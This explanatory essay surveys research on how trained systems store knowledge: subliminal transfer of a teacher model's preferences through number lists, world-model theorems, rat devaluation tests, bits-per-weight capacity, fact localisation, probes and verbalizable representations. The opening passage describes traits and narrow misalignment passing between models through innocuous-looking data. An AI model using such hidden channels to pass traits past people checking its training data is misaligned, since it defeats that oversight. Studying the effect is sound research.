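Most of these experiments used low-rank adaptation, which trains only a small add-on to the weights. The add-on's rank is the number of independent directions in which it can change each weight matrix. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights, so they called it an artifact of the method.

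Feng and colleagues disagree. They adjusted the learning rate separately for each rank and found that transfer was strongest at the lowest rank and declined as rank increased. With 25,800 lists from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student with a rank-1 add-on named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student that had all its weights trained. The fully trained student could also acquire the preference with far more data, but repeating the same lists didn't have the same effect as adding new ones.

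They suggest that anything that pushes training towards simple solutions strengthens the effect. A large network can fit the quirks of individual lists, whereas one general change towards loving cats can explain a little of every list. The compressed genomes described earlier similarly had to leave out details. Feng and colleagues also strengthened transfer by penalizing large changes to the weights, which supports their explanation. But it doesn't account for why Soligo's penalty kept misalignment narrow, and they don't explain when such limits strengthen or suppress a broad effect.

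There is a similar dispute about whether transfer needs an adaptive optimizer, which adjusts the step size for each weight. Blank and colleagues found no transfer with plain gradient descent. They concluded that an adaptive optimizer is needed because, without one, a few weights with very large gradients drown out the signal. But Tang and colleagues got transfer with plain gradient descent at a much higher learning rate, even when they trained all of Pythia's weights. So neither low-rank adaptation nor an adaptive optimizer is necessary, but both can make a large difference.

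Nief and colleagues' claim that the effect is fragile has held up better. The student that named the wolf 50.4% of the time with Qwen's standard opening instruction named it only 12.9% of the time with no instruction. Most of the effect in their cat and eagle students came from changes that act while the network processes the word "Qwen". Nief and colleagues also found no transfer in Llama 3.1, but *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports transfer in Llama-3 models after changes to the training, such as using the same longer instruction in training and testing. Failure to find the effect in one set-up is therefore weak evidence that a model can't show it.

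Whether a list of numbers conveys a preference also depends on the model that learns from it. Tang and colleagues used copies of Pythia from different points in its pretraining as both teachers and students. The same lists of numbers from one fairly early copy gave later copies a stronger preference than they gave the early copy itself.

Whether a signal is a channel for some fact still depends on whether a different fact would have led to a different system. Inspecting the signal or asking what its author meant by it therefore can't settle the question. By that test, the numbers were a channel for the teacher's love of owls, and Layzell's scoring procedure was a channel for facts about the computers in his laboratory, though neither was set up to convey that information.

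## Does avoiding a cliff require a model of cliffs?

A system can store what it has learned or inherited about cliffs in very different forms. For example, three robots might all stop at the same edge. The first has a sensor wired to its brakes, so it stops whenever the ground ahead falls away. The second, like the agent in the cliff grid, stores a number for each move in each place, and its number for stepping forward at the edge is very low. The third uses a world model to work out that stepping forward would make it fall and that the fall would damage it.

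An engineer can tell the robots apart by making the fall harmless. Suppose she covers the ground below the edge with foam, lets each robot detect the foam, and shows it somewhere else that landing on foam does no damage. The robot with the model can combine these facts and drive off the edge the next time it needs to go down. The robot with stored values still stops, because its value for that move hasn't changed. That value will change only after the robot has gone over the edge by accident and landed safely, probably several times. The wired robot will keep stopping no matter how often it lands safely.

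The robot also needs a reason to go down. In the cliff grid, a fall sends the agent back to the start, so an agent with a perfect model would avoid the cliff even if the penalty for a fall were no larger than that for an ordinary step.

Like the wired robot, Gibson and Walk's goats stayed uneasy on the glass, but they may still have learned that it was solid. Many people feel afraid on a glass floor high above the ground even though they know it will hold them. An animal can have both a reflex and a model, and the two can conflict.

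### Food that a rat no longer wants

Psychologists had already developed a test of this kind for rats. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then used lithium chloride injections to make some of the rats ill after eating the pellets, until those rats ate far fewer. They made other rats ill too, but not after eating pellets. When the rats could press the lever again, it delivered nothing, and the rats that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed it less than the others.

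The test required a lever that no longer delivered pellets. Otherwise, the rats could have learned during the test that pressing now led to something unpleasant. Without pellets, a stored value for pressing would have stayed as high as before, so the rats must have connected the lever with that particular food.

In later experiments, rats learned two responses, each of which produced a different food, and the experimenters made them ill after only one of the foods. The rats then favoured the response that had produced the other food, even after a single bout of illness and without tasting the food paired with illness again. A general loss of appetite can't explain this, since it would have affected both responses.

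A similar test for cliffs would use two edges that look alike from above, one over sand and one over water. After the animal had learned what lay below each, the experimenter would make water unpleasant somewhere else. If the animal then avoided only the edge over water, it would have to know where each edge led.

After long training, rats often keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want. The habit forms more easily when pressing faster brings little extra food. So an animal can start out acting on what it expects and later do the same thing out of habit. A goat's avoidance of an edge could change in the same way.

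Failing the test also does not prove that a rat has no model. Rats that have learned to press a lever for a drink may have to taste the drink while very thirsty before they press harder for it. They may know what the lever delivers without knowing how much they would now enjoy it. The rats in Robinson and Berridge's salt experiment did not need such a taste, but they were approaching a cue rather than performing a learned response.

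A designer could also wire a robot to pass any one of these tests without a model. This becomes harder as the tests become more numerous and varied, and several theorems are meant to establish when it becomes impossible.

### Is every good regulator a model?

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to have proved that good control requires making a model. A regulator, in their sense, is anything that responds to a system's state to control an outcome. They measured its success by the entropy of the outcome, which is low when the outcome is predictable.

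Suppose a goat crosses a narrow ridge in a wind that is equally likely to blow from the left or the right. If the goat always leans into the wind, it always stays upright, and the entropy of the outcome is 0 bits. If it leans at random, it falls half the time, and the entropy is 1 bit.

The proof starts with a regulator that varies between two actions in the same state, with different outcomes. It could make the outcome more predictable by always choosing the action that leads to the more common one. Varying the action within a state therefore can't help a regulator reach the lowest possible outcome entropy, and the simplest regulator that reaches it takes one action in each state. Conant and Ashby counted this fixed mapping from states to actions as a model of the system.

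John Wentworth, who works on the theory of AI agents, wrote in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that he might never have seen a mathematics paper with a more misleading title and summary. People usually build models to infer facts about a system from limited information, but Conant and Ashby's regulator already has access to the system's state, so it has nothing to infer. The wired robot would count as a model by their standard because it has one action for a drop and another for level ground. Even a mapping from states to actions that prescribed the same action in every state would count. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee success, since a goat that fell off the ridge every time would have a perfectly predictable outcome.

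Wentworth first strengthened the theorem by giving the regulator only partial information about the state. The best action then depends on how probable each state is given that information, and the simplest optimal regulator chooses its action using only those probabilities. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends this result to outcomes that involve chance.

The regulator still doesn't have to store the probabilities. Suppose a goat in fog would gain 1 unit by reaching some grass and lose 99 by falling. It should step forward only if the chance of a drop is below 1%, so it only needs to remember whether the chance is below 1%.

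Wentworth's second step was to make the regulator store its information before its goal is set. If the grass might turn out to be worth 1 unit or 20, or a fall might lose the goat 50 units or 5,000, the goat has to remember the chance itself. With a rich enough variety of possible goals, the smallest memory that always allows the best choice must contain the probability of every state. This is much closer to what people mean by a model, and it is necessary because one memory has to serve many goals.

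Control engineers have a different theorem, the internal model principle. According to *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), a controller that perfectly cancels a class of disturbances must contain a working copy of whatever generates them. Suppose a steady wind pushes a robot towards an edge at 10 cm per second, and the robot steers back at 0.5 cm per second for every centimetre it is off its path. It will settle 20 cm off the path, where the two speeds balance. To return to the path, it has to keep adding up its past errors until the total produces enough steering to cancel the wind. That total is a simple model of the wind, but it contains no information about what happens at the edge.

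### Competence at many goals

The term "world model" can refer to a learned simulator, a video generator or several other things (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026). *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines it narrowly, as an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, with a known limit on the estimate's error. The paper proves that anyone can extract such a model from the choices of an agent that is good at enough multi-step goals.

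The theorem assumes that the world has a finite number of states, that its probabilities never change, and that the agent can always observe the current state. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other, and it must make its choices without randomness. Finally, the theorem assumes that for every goal with up to *n* steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, so δ limits how far it falls short of a perfect agent.

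In the proof, the agent makes bets. Suppose a loose stone on a path gives way 30% of the time and drops the agent onto a ledge, from which it can climb back. The agent must step on the stone ten times, but first it turns left to bet that the stone will give way at most *r* times, or right to bet that it will give way more than *r* times. It succeeds only if it wins the bet.

For *r* = 2, the chance of at most two falls is 38%, so a perfect agent turns right. For *r* = 3, the chance of at most three falls is 65%, so it turns left. An observer can infer from this switch that the median is three falls in ten tries, and so estimate the chance of a fall at about 30%. The observer needs only the agent's first turn for each value of *r*, and can reconstruct how the whole world works by repeating this for every state, action and result.

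If *p* is the true probability, the error of the estimate is limited by:

error ≤ √(2*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

Ten attempts at the stone make a goal of 21 steps, because each attempt includes getting to the stone and seeing the result. The formula gives these limits:

| True chance of a fall | Steps in the longest goals | Failure rate | Largest error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
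| 30% | 21 | 10% | 15 |
| 30% | 1,001 | 10% | 2.2 |
| 30% | 1,001 | 90% | 6.5 |
| 0.1% | 21 | 10% | 1.1 |
| 0.1% | 1,001 | 10% | 0.15 |

Agents that can manage longer goals must contain more accurate models, even if the agents often fail. But for a fall that happens only once in 1,000 steps, the possible error in the last row is larger than the probability of the fall. Even a very capable agent might therefore satisfy this guarantee without distinguishing a rare fall from one that never happens.

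Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals all end with its next action needs no such model. It only has to know which action is most likely to work. An agent choosing between two stones should pick the one that gives way 1% of the time whether the other gives way 2% or 90% of the time, so its choice doesn't reveal either probability.

The theorem therefore doesn't require the wired robot to contain a model, because it only stops at edges. The robot with stored values doesn't need one either if it has learned values for a single goal. But if it had learned separate values for thousands of long goals, its choices would determine a world model, even if it had never predicted anything. The robot that predicts falls has a model by design, but the theorem would guarantee this only if the robot was also good at many goals.

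The theorem proves that the information is present in an agent's choices, but Richens and colleagues note that it doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan. Adams and Dickinson's test on rats instead shows whether a particular expectation affects a particular action. An agent could also have a good model but plan so badly that the theorem would not apply to it.

A more serious difficulty is that the theorem assumes every state can be reached from every other, and a goat that dies falling off a real cliff can't return to the path. The proof also requires an agent that can take the same step many times, as the one in the cliff grid can. Richens and colleagues suggest that the risk of death may explain why animals evolved world models, since an animal that would die if it failed has to succeed at new tasks the first time. That is plausible, but their theorem doesn't cover a world in which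 the agent can die.

### What the goals force an agent to know

Few real agents are good at every goal. Richens and colleagues tried their method on simulated agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still recovered fairly accurate models of the world from the agents that did well on average.

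In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proved a version of the theorem for such agents, which need only do well on average and may choose at random. In the original theorem, the possible error shrinks towards zero as the goals get longer, but in Nayebi's it never falls below the agent's average shortfall from perfect performance. The recovered model can show how often a stone gives way when the agent steps on it, but not whether a stone that gave way today would have held if the agent had stepped on it differently.

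Nayebi also covers agents that can't observe everything. If two past experiences call for clearly different bets about the future, an agent that bets well must remember them differently. For example, if rocks often fall shortly after a rumble, the agent has to remember whether it has just heard one.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with far fewer goals. In the simplest version, the agent can bet either that a stone will give way on the first step or that it will hold for *s* steps in a row. If the stone gives way 10% of the time, a perfect agent bets that it will hold when *s* is 21 or less, and that it will give way when *s* is 22 or more. From that switch alone, we can work out that the stone's probability of giving way is between 9.96% and 10.27%.

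Cifuentes's result holds even if every place looks the same to the agent. He explains that this is possible because the goals concern the real places, and the agent can achieve them without knowing it. After the first choice, it can wander at random until it has made enough attempts, because there is no time limit. It only has to know which bet is better. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if speed mattered, and that an agent wouldn't need to know the hidden world if the goals concerned only what it could observe.

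These caveats show how much the theorems depend on the agent's goals. An agent that bets well on how often a stone gives way has to know this frequency, and the proofs show that a suitable set of such bets covers the whole world. Nayebi acknowledges that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent makes distinctions its goals never test. Natural selection tested goats on staying alive in the mountains, not on thousands of bets about loose stones. The theorems suggest that an animal with many changing goals probably has a model of whatever matters to them, but they give no reason to expect that a newborn kid uses one when it first stops at an edge.

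### Beliefs that depend on an observer

The wired robot can still have a model in a weaker sense. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them correctly.

Suppose a robot is on a ledge with three squares in a row and a drop beyond the third. Its sensor detects only whether there is a drop directly ahead. In state A the robot drives forward one square, and in state B it backs up one square. After each move, it enters state B if the sensor detects a drop and state A otherwise. If it starts on the first square in state A, it drives to the third, then moves back and forth between the second and third without falling.

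State A occurs only on the first two squares and state B only on the third, so an observer can treat A as the belief "I am on square 1 or 2" and B as the belief "I am on square 3". These beliefs change as a sensible person's would. Someone who knows she is on square 1 or 2, moves forward and detects a drop can conclude that she is on square 3. When the robot backs up from square 3 to square 2, it returns to state A, which also fits square 1. It has lost some information, but its belief is still true.

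The general proof works the same way. A successful regulator has a set of safe combinations of its own state and the state of its surroundings, and once inside that set it never leaves. For each internal state, the observer lists the states of the surroundings that can occur with it in the set, and treats that list as the regulator's belief. Because the system never leaves the set, these beliefs stay consistent with what the regulator senses.

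This avoids the flaws in Conant and Ashby's theorem, but it lets very simple things count as having a model. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop. It holds a door open and has only one internal state, so an observer can credit it with one belief that never changes. They call this interpretation trivial and contrast it with a detective whose beliefs change with every clue. The robot on the ledge is somewhere between the doorstop and the detective.

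They also stress that the observer chooses what counts as the agent, what its goal is, and which safe combinations to consider, so another observer could attribute different beliefs to the same robot. The theorem therefore can't settle whether an internal state is really about the drop, but it shows that the robot's behaviour has a pattern that makes that interpretation possible.

### What makes an inner state about cliffs?

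Alex Flint tried to define knowledge in purely physical terms in a series of posts that began with *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021). He wanted a definition that would let someone examine an object and tell whether knowledge was accumulating in it, but he found counterexamples to each one he tried.

Knowledge doesn't have to resemble what it is about. A map on paper resembles a coast, but a computer can store the same map as a string of ones and zeros that looks nothing like one. Similarly, a goat can know about cliffs without anything in its brain resembling a cliff.

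Mutual information, which measures how much one learns about one thing by examining another, seems more promising, but it doesn't always match knowledge. When a computer searches for an object with a camera, light from the object also falls on the computer's case and slightly disturbs its atoms. With precise enough measurements, one could learn as much about the object's location from the case as from the computer's memory. One could exclude the case by counting only information that survives slightly less precise measurements. But that doesn't help with a computer that examines its own processor and draws a diagram of its circuits. It gains knowledge, although its mutual information with itself was complete from the start. A scar from a fall also carries information about a cliff, but doesn't help a goat avoid one.

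In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (2021), Flint next objected to defining knowledge as whatever leads to useful action, because people can gain knowledge and never use it. If a ship sinks after its crew maps a coastline, the map still contained knowledge even though nobody acted on it. Similarly, a goat that spends its whole life in a flat field may have an inborn wariness of drops that never affects its behavior.

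The philosopher Ruth Millikan's theory can account for these examples. In *Biosemantics* (1989), she argued that what a state represents depends on what helped the mechanisms using that state do their job in the past. Her theory allows something to have a function it never performs. The function of sperm is to fertilize eggs, for instance, even though most never do. The wariness of the goat in the field is about drops because stopping at drops helped its ancestors. The atoms in the computer's case represent nothing, because no mechanism has the job of using them.

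Millikan's theory also explains how an inner state can be wrong. When a goat freezes on the glass of a visual cliff, the state that stops it is about a fall that can't happen. Under this theory, the state is mistaken because it helped earlier goats only when they could fall. An account based only on what triggers the state has trouble explaining the mistake, since the glass triggers it as reliably as a real drop.

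Selection doesn't always give a state one definite meaning, though. Suppose goats had evolved to avoid wind because this kept them away from windy edges. On Millikan's view, the state that turned a goat back would represent the danger of falling, because that danger made turning back useful. Karen Neander, who also bases content on selection, would say the state represents wind, because that is what the mechanism evolved to respond to. Both descriptions fit the same history, so more facts about which goats survived wouldn't decide between them.

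A standard objection is that content shouldn't depend on history. If lightning assembled an exact copy of a goat, the copy would stop at edges as reliably as the original. Millikan would deny that the copy's inner states represented anything yet, whereas Virgo and colleagues' observer could attribute the same beliefs to both animals. This disagreement doesn't affect predictions of what the copy will do, but it does affect whether freezing on the glass counts as a mistake, because a mistake requires a standard that the animal has failed to meet.

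In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea accepts learning as well as natural selection as a source of such standards, so the theory can also apply to an individual's learned responses and to trained machines. Shea also requires the state to bear a relation to the world that helps explain why the system succeeds. That relation may be a simple correlation or a match between the structure of the internal states and that of the world.

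This gives the three robots different kinds of content. If selection or training produced the wired robot's braking signal, the signal is about drops because it correlates with them and the brakes use it. It both indicates a drop and triggers braking, and it has no other use. The stored value represents how good or bad a move is, but not why. In the robot that predicts falls, the links between internal states match how actions lead from place to place, and the robot uses these links to choose a route. Flint's first definition was therefore partly right, because a model has to resemble the world in its structure, although knowledge in general doesn't.

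Shea has also argued that genes can represent an animal's surroundings. On this view, a gene variant that spread because drops were common carries information about drops, and development uses that information to build an animal suited to living near them. Critics see genes only as causes of development, like temperature or food. Shea's answer depends on the claim that selection shaped inheritance to pass on useful information. If it is right, the lineage has a representation of the danger before an individual goat develops a brain.

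A goat can have a state that is about drops without understanding why it stops. Daniel Dennett called this "competence without comprehension". One of his examples is the cuckoo chick, which pushes its host's eggs out of the nest soon after it hatches. The chick has a good reason to do this, since it will get more food, but it doesn't have to know the reason. Selection favoured the behaviour because of its effects, and Dennett held that such a reason can exist without any mind representing it.

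Dennett thought comprehension comes in degrees, and the tests with foam and sugar pellets suggest a way to measure it. An animal understands more of the reason for its behaviour if it stops behaving that way when the reason no longer applies. By this measure, the wired robot understands nothing about falling, and a rat that stops pressing for spoiled food understands what pressing is for. The eighteen-month-olds who backed feet first down drops they refused to walk down are harder to judge. They were clearly not following a reflex to avoid edges, but they may have been predicting the result of each movement or using what they had learned about each one separately.

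## Where does a trained network keep what it knows?

An engineer who tests a robot by covering the ground with foam has to infer what it knows from what it does. If the robot runs on a neural network, she can also read and change every weight. Researchers have used this access to measure how much a network can store, to search for where it keeps a particular fact, and to find out what form its knowledge takes.

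### Two bits per weight

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured storage with invented facts, so they knew exactly how much information the facts contained. They made up as many as 20 million people and gave each a random gender, birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer. A birth city chosen from 200 carries 7.6 bits, for example, and the six attributes total about 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name.

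They turned these facts into short biographies, trained language models on them from scratch, and checked what probability each model gave to the correct answers, ignoring the wording around the facts. A model that gave someone's correct birth city a probability of 100% counted as storing all 7.6 bits. A model that gave it 50% was one bit short, so it counted as storing 6.6.

When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored slightly more than 2 bits per weight, and none stored more than 2.3. This held for models with one million to 500 million weights. With only 100 appearances, the figure fell to about 1. When worthless text made up seven-eighths of the training data, models stored only a twentieth as much about facts that appeared 100 times as they did without it. Putting a special token in front of every useful passage, much as a web address identifies a page from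 Wikipedia, raised this to half.

At 2 bits each, 8 billion weights can hold 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes, which is more than twice what the human genome could store. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that the English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge. A real model of that size probably holds much less than 2 gigabytes of facts, because many facts appear only a few times in its training data, among a lot of other text.

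Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got about 3.6 bits per weight from a different test. They trained models on random strings of 64 tokens, each chosen from 2,048 possibilities, so each token carries 11 bits and each string 704. They calculated how many bits someone with the model would still need to write down the strings, and counted the rest as memorized. As they added strings, the memorized total rose and then levelled off. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

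A model can do nothing with random strings except memorize them, and every token it memorizes counts towards its total. Allen-Zhu and Li's models also had to learn how English sentences work, and to connect a name with a birthday however the sentence was worded. This probably explains much of the difference. The higher figure is closer to the total amount a network can store, and the lower one to the amount it can store as facts it can use.

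Even the higher figure leaves little room for memorizing ordinary training text. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights that trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could store one bit for every 520 tokens. In their own experiments with ordinary text, models memorized individual passages until they were full, and only then began to improve on new text. One theory is that a full network has to save space by using the same information for many passages.

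Later measurements vary with the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 bits per weight with random labels, but doesn't claim this is the most its networks could hold. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, report that the number of facts a network can memorize grows exponentially with its width (how many numbers it uses to represent each token).

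The exponential growth is consistent with the figure of 2 bits per weight, because it is measured without counting most of the weights. In the largest test, a network memorized 49,920 random facts, each with one of 16,640 items as its answer. Each fact takes about 14 bits to store, for a total of about 700,000. The network had 4,617 weights in its processing layers and about 316,000 more in a table with 19 weights for each item, so it stored about 2.2 bits per weight.

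| What the network stored | Bits per weight | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 3.5–3.8 | Morris and colleagues |
| Random facts about numbered items | 2.0–2.2 in larger tests | Basareh and colleagues |
| Invented biographies, 1,000 appearances | about 2 | Allen-Zhu and Li |
| Invented biographies, 100 appearances | about 1 | Allen-Zhu and Li |
| Random labels | about 0.8 | *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* |

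All these experiments used small networks and artificial data, but *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses the link between size and factual knowledge to estimate the number of weights in commercial models whose makers don't publish it.

### Looking for the place of a fact

A transformer processes each token in a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, then a feed-forward part processes every token separately. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues tried to find out where in the stack a model keeps a particular fact.

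Their method, causal tracing, starts with a sentence that the model completes correctly, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". The researchers add random noise to the name until the model no longer answers "German". They then restore the original activity at one token in one layer at a time. If the answer comes back, that place seems to matter. The results pointed to feed-forward parts in the middle layers, at the last token of the name. The team could also make a model give a different answer by changing weights there. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Socio-Political Frames in Language Models* (2025) gives the usual summary of this work, that feed-forward layers hold much of a model's common knowledge and researchers can edit it locally.

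In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues found almost no connection between where tracing locates a fact and where editing it works best. Once they accounted for which layer was edited, the tracing results explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in how well edits worked. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the fact was stored in the edited place. An edit anywhere along the path to the network's answer can change that answer, even if the fact is stored elsewhere.

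Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the layers a model needs to recall a fact. They ran the sentence about Merkel through the model but replaced the activity in some layers with the activity from the same sentence about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need Merkel's name in those layers. They repeated this for 2,000 facts in each of two models.

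On average, the name had to pass through about six steps in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and about eight in Qwen3 8B, which has 36. Both counts include the first step, which turns the name into numbers. The needed layers were often not consecutive. In about 80% of cases, the researchers also found a second set of layers that could produce the answer, usually a longer set that extended deeper into the model.

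Hochman and colleagues conclude that models store facts across many layers. Their evidence supports distributed recall better than distributed storage, because a layer may be necessary only to convert information into a form that later layers can use. This could also explain Hase's result, since an edit could work at any necessary step, wherever the fact is stored. It's unclear whether the models use the second set of layers when nobody intervenes.

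Allen-Zhu and Li provide separate evidence that models can store facts in attention as well as in feed-forward parts. When they removed every feed-forward part, their models still stored about 2 bits per weight if each fact appeared 1,000 times. When each fact appeared only 100 times, these models stored less than two-thirds as much as complete ones, so feed-forward parts may still make facts easier to learn. A replication study, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025), also found no support for the claim that models store facts at the position of the name.

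### Facts that work in one direction

Counting bits doesn't show whether a model can use what it has stored. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on a single fixed biography per person, the models stored nearly as much as before. But they had found earlier that models could hardly ever answer questions using facts memorized this way. The models had learned to continue a particular text rather than learning a fact such as someone's birthday.

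A model may be able to recall a fact in only one direction. Suppose a model is trained on the sentence "Grey Tooth is the highest cliff in Norland", in which both names are invented, and learns to answer questions about Grey Tooth. It may still be unable to name the highest cliff in Norland. Lukas Berglund and colleagues described this failure in 2023 and called it the reversal curse.

Next-token prediction is a likely explanation. Training on the sentence makes "the highest cliff in Norland" more likely after "Grey Tooth", but it doesn't have to make "Grey Tooth" more likely after the description. A model may be unable to give the name when prompted with the description, even if it can identify a coded city from thousands of distances.

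Failing to reverse a sentence isn't always a mistake, since "Goats are mammals" doesn't imply that mammals are goats. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines the reversal curse using relations that have a proper inverse. If Anna is Ben's teacher, then Ben is Anna's pupil.

*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) used artificial facts to test whether models fail because they don't understand such inverses. It concludes that they do understand them, and fail mainly because of the order of the training text. Models trained on facts in both orders did almost equally well in both directions. Diffusion language models, which can fill in missing words anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right, are also less sensitive to order. The reversal curse therefore isn't a general limit on neural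 networks, though it still occurs in ordinary language models. People who use large models probably notice it mostly with obscure facts, because texts tend to state well-known ones in both directions.

Networks can also save space when they are trained on both directions of a relation. Basareh and colleagues trained some networks on relations such as "is a sibling of", with every fact given in both directions. For all but the smallest datasets, these networks could be narrower than networks that memorized the same number of unrelated facts, so they presumably didn't store the two directions entirely separately.

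### Chess concepts that nobody taught

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Each result (a win, draw or loss) carried at most 1.6 bits of information. Tom McGrath and colleagues wanted to know whether AlphaZero had still developed concepts that people use, such as king safety.

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reports a study using probes, which are simple statistical models trained to predict some property from a network's internal activity. The probes could recover many human chess concepts from the trained network, although it had never seen a human game. Many of these concepts became detectable around the time AlphaZero's knowledge of openings was developing quickly. AlphaZero and human players played the same game, just as Lorenz's fishes and cephalopods lived in the same water.

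These probes could find only concepts the researchers had thought to look for. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero for concepts new to people, then illustrated them with chess positions. Four leading grandmasters got better at solving such positions. The group was very small, and practice alone might explain some of the improvement. But the result suggests that people can learn a concept from a machine's examples even when nobody has a word for it.

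### What a probe can prove

A successful probe proves that someone can read a piece of information out of a network's activity, but not that the network uses it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a network that adds three numbers. Given 2, 3 and 4, one unit holds 5, the sum of the first two numbers, another holds 9, the sum of all three, and another holds 4, the last number.

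The output copies only the unit that holds 9. A probe can read the sum of the first two numbers perfectly from the unit that holds 5, but changing that 5 to 100 would leave the answer at 9. Similarly, a probe might detect a drop from a robot's camera signals even if the robot never used those signals to choose its moves.

A probe can also learn the answers itself, for instance by memorizing which words are nouns. Researchers check for this with a control task, in which they give each word a random label. According to *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), comparing the two tasks shows how far the probe's success depends on the concept. If the probe learns the random labels just as well, its success at identifying nouns is weak evidence that the network represents them.

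Researchers have to change the information to test whether a network uses it. Elazar and colleagues removed the pattern a probe had found and measured how much worse the model performed. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) notes their finding that a probe's accuracy needn't match the importance of the information it detects.

A probe can also miss information that the network uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image networks that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activity in the parts of the network that represented the objects changed the answer, although probes could recover little about the count from those parts. In the last layer, probes could read the count from them, but replacing their activity no longer changed the answer.

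McGrath's probes therefore show that AlphaZero's activity contains information about human chess concepts, but they don't show by themselves that AlphaZero uses those concepts to choose moves. The theorems on world models also leave open whether an agent uses its model to choose actions.

### Knowledge that a model uses without words

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a study of the concepts a language model can put into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* assigns a pattern of internal activity to each token in the model's vocabulary. Adding a little of that pattern tends to make the model more likely to write the token, immediately or later. The researchers averaged this effect over 1,000 texts to find patterns that make a word available across contexts.

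In one test, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The pattern for "spider" appeared in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, swapping the patterns produced the answer that matched the new concept 70% of the time. This is much better evidence that the model uses these patterns than a successful probe would be.

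One word pattern can serve several purposes, whereas the braking signal in the wired robot had only one. Exchanging "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But in a broader test with countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 exchanges gave the expected answer.

These patterns account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activity, and the model can do a great deal without them. In one experiment, researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped its pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

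Another experiment used text with lines of roughly equal length. The model ended its own lines at about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length. But no number appeared among the strongest word patterns, and swapping number patterns didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, number patterns appeared and the model output "46". Swapping the patterns for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties changed the output to "65".

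The model therefore used the length without having it in a form it could report, though it could produce that form when asked. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares such processing with the way people adjust their posture without noticing. A model's explanation of its own behaviour may thus come from a different process than the behaviour itself, although this doesn't show that a model has knowledge it can never report.

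The "global workspace" in the title comes from a theory of consciousness in which the brain makes a small part of its activity available to many processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has subjective experience. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss that question in a commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* Their questions also led to some changes in the study while it was under way.

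The method covers only concepts that a single token can name, so it may miss others that the model could describe in several words. Exchanges also worked poorly for small numbers written as words. Either the model handles these numbers without the word patterns, or the method hasn't found the patterns it uses for them. So when the method doesn't detect a concept, that is only weak evidence that the model can't report it.
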